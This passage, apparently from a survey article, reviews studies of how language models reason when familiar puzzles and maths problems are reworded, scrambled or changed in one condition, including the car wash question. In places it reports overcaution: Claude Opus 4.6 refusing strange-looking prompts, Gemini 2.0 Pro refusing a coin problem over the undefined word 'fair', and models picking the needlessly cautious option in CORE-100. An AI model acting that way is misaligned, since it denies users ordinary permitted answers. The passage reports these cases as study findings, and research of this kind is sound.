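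They did show that such a leak would produce this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B solved almost none of the original versions before they trained it on examples of the puzzle. After that, it solved most of them, as well as the version with Bob, but still failed on the new puzzle.

The test for reasoning models replaced the siblings with male and female friends, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the problem in training. Average scores improved, but they still swung between versions of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and o1-mini 53%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output scored 0.3%, even though it scored 94% on MATH-500, a much harder set of problems. OpenAI's o1-preview did better, with much smaller swings.

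These results come from only four to six sets of numbers per puzzle, and the newest models tested date from 2025. They show that a model can do very well on hard mathematics and still fail consistently on a simple question, but not whether the models of late 2026 have the same problem.

### Disguised languages and famous grids

A model can sometimes get the right answer without doing the task. Linguistics olympiad puzzles give a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar from them. A model that has already learned Welsh can solve a Welsh puzzle by translating directly, without using the clues.

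Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, prevented this by changing the spelling in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They replaced letters in the puzzle language consistently throughout each puzzle, producing up to six disguised versions of it. They couldn't swap letters freely because many puzzles depend on relationships between sounds. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, and -suz after o or u. Separating e from i would break this rule, so they swapped vowels only in whole pairs. Experts wrote separate replacement rules for every puzzle, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed that a sample still had the same solutions.

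The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 came first. Several further tests suggest that knowledge of the languages accounts for much of the gap:

- With the essential clues removed, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it simply produced the correct Welsh.
- Among the harder puzzles, those in languages with more speakers tended to lose more. Scores on the Japanese and Italian puzzles fell by almost 60 points.
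- Scores fell by a similar amount on five puzzles from 2025 that were not yet online, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

Forcing one multilingual model to read the text letter by letter did not raise its scores, which makes tokenisation a less likely cause.

People also do slightly worse on the disguised versions, scoring 5.7 points lower in a randomised trial with 172 participants and six fairly easy puzzles. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles, so unfamiliar spelling may explain their entire drop on easy material. The average drop across all models was 8.6 points.

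Khouja and colleagues also report that GPT-5 scores 29% when they count only its lowest score across the versions of each puzzle. They take this as a sign of brittle reasoning, and it may be. But picking the lowest of several scores would lower the result even if spelling had no effect, because a model's answers also vary by chance. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its 48% is a poor guide to current systems.

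Grid puzzles test a different kind of knowledge, the memory of a finished solution. In the "Zebra" and "Einstein" puzzles, which many websites reprint, the solver fills a grid of 25 cells using clues about who lives next to whom, who keeps which pet and so on. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, renamed the items but kept the logic of every clue. They replaced one to five categories, such as drinks with hobbies. In another version they kept the categories and changed only the items, such as yellow to azure.

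In Beyer and Reed's tests, GPT-4o filled in nearly every cell of the original Einstein puzzle correctly. It did little better than the 20% expected from guessing when all five categories were new, or when only the items changed, such as yellow becoming azure. DeepSeek-R1 coped with one or two new categories but got worse with more. It still did better than chance when only the items changed. GPT-4o's drop is good evidence that it recalled the original solution, because a procedure for solving the puzzle should not depend on the name of a colour. However, Beyer and Reed used only three renamed versions of each type and did not test models newer than R1.

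### The order of the premises

If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C is true, whatever order those three facts come in. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the order affects language models, using rules about invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Each problem needed 4 to 12 rules, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. The table shows accuracy on problems with 12 rules, all needed for the proof.

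| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they often invented the fact that would make it apply. These errors seem to come from a learned pattern, since following the order of the text works for most written explanations. Adding rules that the proof did not need made the effect larger.

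Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems. In one, Thomas withdraws fifty $20 bills, loses ten on the way home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, ending with 240 of them. The reordered version mentions the loss last but still says it happened on the way home. Models subtracted ten bills at the end and answered 290.

GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on the full set fell from 94% to 85%, but this probably overstates the effect, because Chen and colleagues used a program that tried new orderings until a model failed. They then rewrote the problem by hand if the right answer was still the same. Gardner and colleagues had deliberately avoided choosing edits based on whether a model failed. The logic problems don't have this flaw, since a program set the order without checking the models' answers.

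Reordering a problem can also improve a model's answers. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) shuffled the statements in a set of reasoning problems, which improved GPT-4o's results and worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the order of the premises made most of the models it tested less likely to commit certain fallacies, and people show a similar effect.

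The order in which a problem is presented still affects reasoning models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), randomly reordering the clauses of a logic problem significantly lowered their accuracy. Order seems to matter much less once the reasoning has been written out. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains of thought and asked models for the final answer, and accuracy barely changed.

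### Scrambled words and letters

Scrambling the text is a harsher test because the model must first recover the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The changes include reversing the order of sentences, words or the letters within words, mixing two problems together, and writing the text back and forth across a grid. When a change needed decoding, the prompt explained how to undo it.

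On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drops were much larger for open models, at 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the strange-looking prompts, so its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of change. All the models coped fairly well when a prompt replaced words with their opposites and listed the replacements, or inserted "not not" before words. The open models had much more trouble when the change split the text into single letters, and Qwen3 fell to 0% on some of these tasks. Direction affected even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

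Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. That may be partly true, but the test combines decoding with mathematics, so a model that can't recover the question may fail even if it could solve the problem. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit also counted as wrong, which penalises slow decoding. Because the problems are public and their answers unchanged, a model that recognises one from a few decoded words could recall the solution. GPT-5.4's small drop is therefore better evidence of skilled decoding than of skilled mathematics.

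Older models could sometimes handle disordered input too. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 still did reasonably well on reasoning tests after a large share of the words had their letters or positions scrambled.

### When a change should alter the answer

A model should give the same answer after a change only if the correct answer stays the same. BERT scored 0% on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects because it ignored a change in word order that changed the correct answer. Sentence order can also affect the answer when a story lists events without saying when they happened. Chen and colleagues removed GSM8K problems of this kind because reordering their sentences would have changed the answer.

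Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question moves the right answer to a different letter. This lowers the score of a model that prefers a particular letter, but not of one that has memorised the wording of the answer. Replacing the right option with "none of the others" removes the memorised wording, but the model then has to reject every remaining option, which may be harder even for a model that has memorised nothing.

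Golsefid's study included a version of this second test. Some of the altered GSM8K questions had no answer, so the correct response was to flag the problem instead of giving a number. All four models did this for over 90% of questions with essential information missing. When the question had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at solving the original questions, flagged 47%.

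o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed steady under rewording and irrelevant sentences, as they should have, but they also failed to change course when they needed to. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, though the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt. Golsefid also used GPT-4o mini to judge the responses and did not check a sample of its judgments against human ratings.

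## Well-known problems with one condition changed

A model is especially likely to repeat the usual calculation when a question resembles a famous one. Many websites print the same puzzle with the same solution, so a model can learn the wording, method and answer together. Changing one condition leaves the prompt almost identical to the text that preceded the old solution in training, so the model may produce that solution again. Such a change differs from an irrelevant added clause because it alters the right answer, and from an unstated requirement because the prompt states the new condition.

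### A hundred lockers

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. One hundred closed lockers stand in a row. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second locker, and the third changes every third locker, closing it if open and opening it if closed. This continues until 100 people have walked past. How many lockers are open at the end?

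A locker changes once for every whole number that divides its number. Divisors usually come in pairs (1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4 for 12), so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. Square numbers are the exception because one divisor pairs with itself, as 6 does for 36. There are ten squares from 1 to 100, so ten lockers are open.

The edited locker puzzle stops after the second person has closed every even-numbered locker, so 50 of the 100 lockers are still open. A Gemini model answered 10 for both versions, which is correct only for the original.

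The edit makes the puzzle far easier, so greater difficulty can't explain this error, though it might explain errors on sums in base 9. A model that solved the original by reasoning should easily solve the version in which only two people walk past.

### How much accuracy falls

Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 97 puzzles common on the internet and wrote a trivial version of each by hand, changing as little text as possible. They call these versions Unpuzzles. Four people graded the models' answers.

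Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese problems mostly at elementary-school level, with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. The 17 people who wrote the changed versions had to keep the wording close to the original but make the solution completely different, so they could not just change the numbers. Each changed problem also had to have only one reasonable answer.

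In one original problem, a boat sails downstream for 8 hours. It moves at 15 km/h in still water and the current flows at 3 km/h, so it covers 144 km (18 × 8) and needs 12 hours to return at 12 km/h. In the changed version, the boat drifts downstream at the current's 3 km/h. It covers only 24 km and needs 2 hours to return, but OpenAI's o1 still answered 12 hours.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 changed versions of 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles. The title is their term for a remembered solution that no longer fits the puzzle.

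The table shows accuracy for models that appear in at least two of the studies. Dashes mark models that a study did not include.

| Model | Unpuzzles: original / trivial | RoR-Bench text: original / changed | Phantom Recall: changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% / 20% | 73% / 21% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% / 28% | 70% / 22% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% / 48% | 77% / 27% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% / 60% | 86% / 23% | – |
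| o1 | 87% / 60% | 86% / 30% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% / 63% | – | 58% |
| o3 | 88% / 74% | – | 60% |

On RoR-Bench's text problems, accuracy fell by 52 points on average, and by more than 60 for several of the best models, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model had five tries at every problem, and o1 got 57% of the changed problems wrong all five times.

The size of these drops depends partly on how the researchers chose their problems. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to start again if the models didn't. Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on their original puzzles as near-perfect, but their scores in the table cover only the changed versions. The studies are good evidence that the failure exists, but they don't show how often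 an arbitrary edit to a famous problem would cause it.

Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. In one Phantom Recall riddle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald. A model that answered that the river was frozen would get no credit, although the riddle says the day is hot, which counts against that answer.

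Newer models generally did better, but not on every puzzle. On Unpuzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score dropped 62 points and o3's dropped 13. In Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 changed puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. On RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on the changed problems with its thinking mode on (25%) as with it off (27%).

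### Old solutions in new answers

Malek and colleagues also checked the responses for assumptions and reasoning steps from the original puzzle. In the eight models they checked, between 73% and 91% of the wrong answers contained some. Even o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the old solution almost exactly for about a fifth of the trivial puzzles. These figures are probably too high for edited puzzles in general, because the puzzle writers kept edits that triggered the old solution.

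One puzzle is to work out how many crossings four people and their supplies need if their boat can carry only 100 kg. In the edited version, the limit is 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total weight as 290 kg and noted that it was within the limit. It then wrote that "they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg" and planned five crossings instead of one.

A model can also reach the right answer while still following the old solution. Another puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For a single colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3. The differences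 here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

The edited puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, which leaves all 47 chameleons maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered that this was impossible. OpenAI's o1 answered that it was possible, but only after finding that the kind of argument used for the original puzzle did not rule it out. That doesn't prove it is possible, and o1 never mentioned pairing purple chameleons with yellow ones, which would have proved it.

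Malek and colleagues reworded 64 trivial puzzles to test whether models fail because they remember the original text or because they are weak at the logic. In one puzzle, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a fan of a different team.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
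| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this part of the study did better on the reworded versions. GPT-4o recovered about three-quarters of its drop and o1 a third, so familiar wording seems to explain much of the problem for some models and less for others. But the comparison probably exaggerates the recovery. Language models wrote the reworded versions, and the researchers kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it, while the trivial puzzles had gone through the opposite selection.

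RoR-Bench's images provide weaker evidence of the same effect. Many show famous optical illusions. One shows identical shaded diamonds that, taken together, seem to get darker from top to bottom. The changed question asks whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom. The answer is no, because each one gets lighter.

GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the original image questions and 18% on the changed ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 58% to 34%. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often named the illusion in their answers, while the Claude models usually didn't. Naming the illusion may have led the models to give the usual answer, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways, and the test has only 57 pairs.

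### Problems with no solution

In 32 of RoR-Bench's text problems, the change leaves nothing to solve. In one, the question is which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. Without extra help, o1 gave an acceptable answer to 14% of these problems and DeepSeek-R1 to 3%. Most models in Golsefid's test flagged impossible premises about as rarely.

The unsolvable problems account for only part of the overall drop. Without them, o1's accuracy on the changed text problems would be about 34% instead of 30%.

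Yan and colleagues then told the models to take each problem literally and showed them another unsolvable problem with its answer. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58% and o1's from 14% to 41%, so these models could recognise many of the unsolvable problems but usually didn't without this help. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%.

### Changing the numbers, the wording or the method

AtmosCoder-Bench (Ran et al., August 2026) compares changes that preserve the usual method with changes that invalidate it. It has 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and environment. The model writes a short program for each problem, and the grader scores the number the program returns.

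Multiple-choice options can hide a model's calculation errors. On 670 problems from another benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with four options to choose from but 60% when it had to compute the answer without them. Part of that difference came from faulty answer keys and lucky guesses. After Ran and colleagues accounted for both, the models still scored 12 to 27 percentage points higher with options. In many cases, a model computed a wrong value and then picked the closest option.

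For 346 of the 436 textbook problems, Ran and colleagues generated five versions with new numbers. For example, in a question about the standard temperature and pressure at a given height, they changed the height from 2.5 km to 2.024 km. They also reworded every problem in five ways without changing the numbers. They tested 16 model configurations, counting the same model with reasoning mode on and off as two.

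Neither new numbers nor new wording made a statistically significant difference to any configuration's score, after a correction for the number of tests. With new numbers, the changes ranged from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.6, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 99.4% to 98.0%. With new wording, the changes ranged from a drop of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.7. Only 1.7% of the wrong answers to the renumbered problems matched the answer to the original, so models rarely repeated a memorized answer.

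Ran and colleagues also tested nine configurations three times on each of the 67 traps, where the usual method gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often a model failed a trap after solving the original problem.

| Model | Failure rate, reasoning off | Failure rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
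| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 3% |

In the clearest case, two balls on a frictionless surface at 43° north start moving straight toward each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation makes each ball drift to its right. The task is to find the speed at which they just miss each other.

The usual method assumes that the balls are tiny compared with the distance between them. It treats them as meeting halfway, and requires their combined sideways drift by then to equal one diameter. If S is the distance between their centres, d is the diameter and f is the strength of the rotation effect at that latitude, the speed is

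v = fS² ÷ 4d

The exact formula is

v = f(S² − d²) ÷ 4d

If S is 100 times d, the two results differ by only 0.01%. But in the trap, the balls are 4 cm wide and their centres are 8 cm apart, so S² is 64 and S² − d² is 48, and the usual method gives a speed that is a third too high. Only 5 of the 27 runs got this right, while 18 gave exactly the answer the usual method produces. Those 18 runs came from seven of the nine configurations, all of which had solved the original problem.

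Ran and colleagues describe four other traps in similar detail. Each row below covers 27 runs.

| What changed | Why the usual method fails | Right | Predicted wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The balls are large relative to the distance | They would touch well before halfway | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| The winds are at 80° north on a round Earth | The usual formulas are for a flat surface | 6 | 12 | 9 |
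| An "east wind" becomes an "eastward wind" | An east wind blows from the east, and an eastward wind blows toward it | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| The heat flow is an average over a layer of air | The formula needs the value at the ground, which is twice as large | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| The question asks for a speed that includes the Earth's rotation | The usual formula gives the speed relative to the ground | 12 | 4 | 11 |

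These are selected examples, so the share of predicted errors may be lower across all 67 traps. A solver who missed a subtle point of physics would also get the predicted answer, and the two-ball problem contains no sign that the approximation has failed, so these traps isolate the effect of memory less well than the locker problem does. The six types of trap varied widely in difficulty. Models solved 87% of those that involved the wrong kind of average, but only 42% of those that, like the two-ball problem, pushed an approximation beyond its limits.

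Ran and colleagues conclude that leading models remain weak when a condition invalidates a familiar method. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a 3% failure rate is only about two traps per run, but it fits the hardest type of trap. The selection process partly favours the strongest models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the traps and a leading model had to solve each one. However, some candidates came from problems on which several strong models had already made the same mistake.

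GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest models. GPT-6 Astra followed nearly all the redefinitions in Wu and Xiao's questions, which is encouraging, but the change is explicit in a prompt that redefines a word. In the two-ball problem, the model has to work out that its usual method no longer applies.

### Could the model have taken the edit for a typing error?

People who pose a famous puzzle usually mean the standard version, so a small change could be a mistake. A model that answers the standard version may be correcting for a presumed mistake, in which case its wrong answers would be little evidence of how well it reasons.

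One of the Phantom Recall puzzles supports this objection. Three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide head-on. The official answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance is 3/4, since only two of the eight combinations avoid a collision. One response answered 3/4 and explained that it was reading the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That reading is sensible, and a user could have corrected it because the response stated it.

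Yan and colleagues tested the objection by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. Accuracy on the changed text problems rose from 30% to 41% for o1, from 27% to 37% for GPT-4.5 and from 23% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1. With the instruction, models scored an average of 47 points below their original results, compared with 52 points without it. Correcting supposed typos therefore seems to explain about a tenth of the average drop, and about a fifth for o1. The share could be larger, since models might keep correcting apparent mistakes despite the instruction.

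The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. The model refused to answer a problem about whether a coin game was fair because the problem did not define "fair".

Another version of the experiment put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which should have made the difference easier to spot. Together with the instruction to read literally, this raised o1's accuracy to 49%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, which told models not to rely on memorised solutions or on assumptions about what a puzzle normally means. It raised the accuracy of five open models by 5 to 10 points, but none got above 56%.

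Results on the reworded Unpuzzles can't show whether models fail on the Unpuzzles because they recall a remembered solution or because they assume the changed condition is a typing error. Moving the chameleon puzzle to a football crowd removes both the text that might trigger a remembered solution and any reason to suspect a typing error, so both explanations predict that accuracy will improve.

The content of the wrong answers is better evidence against the objection. A model that took the edit for a mistake should go back to the old condition, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the new 300 kg limit in its answer about the boat. In the two-ball trap, the models put the new sizes and distances into the old formula. In one run of the heat-flow trap, GPT-5.5 labelled the given number in its program as an average over the layer, then used it as if it were the value at the ground. These models included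 the new condition in their work but did not change their method to fit it.

Ran and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an unedited problem. Models had to calculate how far downwind of a chimney people could smell a chemical, and the problem specified a set of coefficients known as Turner's. In one set of runs, 23 responses used formulas from another set, Briggs's, and 21 of those called them Turner's. Most of the 23 put the distance at about 0.47 km instead of 0.54 km. Ran and colleagues present this as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on what leading models can't do.

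## Everyday associations against unstated requirements

Most of the altered puzzles state the condition that makes the usual answer wrong. In everyday questions, people often leave such a condition out because it seems too obvious to mention. On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted such a question. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered "walk". The post soon drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

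The learned regularity here is that people walk short distances, and "walk" is the shortcut answer.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reported a larger test, done for Opper, a company that sells access to language models and tools for adding context to prompts. Opper therefore has some interest in showing that models fail without those tools. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models chose "walk". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 5 were right every time, 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were right all ten times, GPT-5 was right seven times, and GPT-5.2 was never right.

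Some of the right answers came with reasons that had little to do with the car. In the single-run test, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better over their ten runs. But this is a weak measure of what people can do. Rapidata reaches people through short surveys in mobile apps, which they can take instead of watching an ad, and they lose nothing by answering wrongly. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else answered at random, only 43% would need to have read it properly to produce this result.

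The question itself also raises doubt, because someone who needs to get a car to a car wash has no reason to ask whether to walk. A listener who takes the question as sincere might assume that the car is already there. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such challenges as tests of whether a model can work out what a user means. Danilevsky notes that people would find a model unbearable if it always asked for clarification, but they also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions.

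A few of the wrong answers may come from reading the question as if the car were already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking there and then driving the car through. But Wunderlich found that the wrong answers typically gave the same reasons, that walking 50 metres is efficient, saves fuel and is better for the environment. These reasons apply to ordinary errands and don't depend on an unusual reading of the question.

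### Distance and purpose

Li and colleagues started from the car wash question in *The Model Says Walk*, but their later revision changed the paper's main conclusion. The first version reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. It also reported that none of 14 models scored above 75% when a question counted as correct only if all ten answers were right, and that a hint raised scores by about 15 points. These results suggested that models overlook unstated requirements. The revised version tests whether a model's decision changes when the requirement no longer applies, which affects how each of those results can be interpreted.

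The figures on distance come from open models, whose word probabilities anyone can read directly. Li and colleagues calculated a score for each prompt:

s = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers then changed one part of the prompt at a time and measured how far the score moved. The ratios of 8.7 and 38 come from a version in which the new goal was to buy a coffee and the new distance was 100 km. A change from 100 metres to 100 km is extreme, so its larger effect is unsurprising. When vaguer wording replaced each part, the highest ratio fell from 38 to about 19. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was 0.5, so the goal mattered more. The revised paper treats these ratios only as a rough ranking.

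A better test compares the car wash with a coffee shop at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 km. A model that applied the requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. The table shows the shortest distance at which each model preferred to drive.

| Model | To the car wash | To the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
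| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

All seven models switched from walking to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash, so the requirement had some effect. But six of them still favored walking below that distance. These scores measure a model's preference before it writes any reasoning, so they may understate how well the same models would do if they reasoned first.

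### Errors in both directions

For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. In its basic questions, a cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. The requirement may be that something is present, like the car, that the chosen means can do the job (a person on foot can't carry a sofa home), that a shop offers the service, or that the shop is open.

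The best model on HOB was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 74.6% of the prompts right on all ten tries. HOB includes 141 rewritten questions in which the requirement no longer applies, such as picking up a gift card from the car wash. By the same strict measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.5% of the basic questions right and 60.3% of the rewritten ones. The averages for all 14 models were 69% and 51%. So the low overall scores came partly from models making the opposite mistake of applying a requirement that was not there.

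HOB doesn't measure that mistake well. Its rewritten questions often differ from the originals in several ways, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders less often on the rewritten questions than on the others. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, in which the two questions in each pair differ by a single small edit.

Besides the pair, each of the 100 scenarios has a version that states the requirement and one that adds an unhelpful clause of the same length. The unhelpful clause tests whether extra text alone changes the answer. The model chooses between two options, and the cautious one comes first in 43 scenarios and second in 57, so a model would gain little by always picking the same position.

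The researchers dropped scenarios with a debatable requirement. One depended on household bleach being unable to chlorinate a pool, though it can, and another on jewellers not replacing watch batteries, though many do.

Ten models answered every version seven times in July 2026. The first two columns show accuracy. Selectivity is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that chooses the cautious option equally often in both cases.

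| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 75% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
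| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |

All ten models would have scored higher on a test with only the first kind of question. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first instead of fourth, and DeepSeek R1 fifth instead of second.

A cautious model can answer correctly without noticing an unstated requirement. GPT-5.4's most common answer was the cautious one in 92 of the 100 scenarios where that was correct. In 29 of those 92, it still gave the cautious answer after the edit had made it wrong. Its correct answers in those 29 scenarios are therefore poor evidence that it had noticed the requirement.

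This caution might be sensible when a model is unsure, because taking the car unnecessarily wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash without it wastes the whole trip. But the people who rated the questions chose the cautious option about 97% of the time when the requirement applied and 10% of the time when it didn't. These figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. They still show that people saw little need for caution in the edited versions, where Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious option 39% of the time.

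The models also still made the original mistake, mostly when the unstated requirement was that something be present. When the cautious option was correct in these cases, they chose it 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average. There are only 16 scenarios of this type, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference from the other types is too large to be chance.

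CORE-100 also estimates more carefully how much a hint helps. For Llama 4 Scout, stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 points more than the unhelpful clause did. The difference was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. For the other seven models it was 7 points or less, partly because most of them were already close to 100%.

### Prompts that seem to help

Li and colleagues tested whether three general instructions help models use what they may already know, such as that a car wash needs a car. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that the goal requires, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically significant gain after correction for the number of tests. In that case, breaking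 the goal into steps or resources raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 more cautious in general. Its accuracy barely changed when a requirement applied, but it wrongly chose the cautious option 5 points more often when none did. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, increased unnecessary caution much more. DeepSeek R1's rose by 31 points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy barely changed on the questions where caution was correct, so an ordinary test would not have shown this decline.

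On HOB, the same condition-listing prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's strict score over all 500 prompts from 51% to 58%. The gain came from the rewritten questions, where the score rose from 28% to 58%. On the basic questions, where the prompt was supposed to help, the score fell from 67% to 57%.

GPT-5.4's results on HOB are harder to dismiss, because the prompt raised its strict score by 11 points on the basic questions and 12 on the rewritten ones. This gain did not carry over to CORE-100, and Li and colleagues can't say why, because the two benchmarks differ in wording, answer format and grading. They also tried only one wording of each prompt. The results give good reason to distrust gains measured on one kind of question, but they don't rule out a prompt that helps.

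Such gains can be fragile even on the original question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials when its instructions contained only STAR, a framework for structured reasoning. When STAR was one part of a long prompt written for a real product, the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Only 2 of those 6 answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other answers mentioned it but did not recommend driving.

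### Results on newer models

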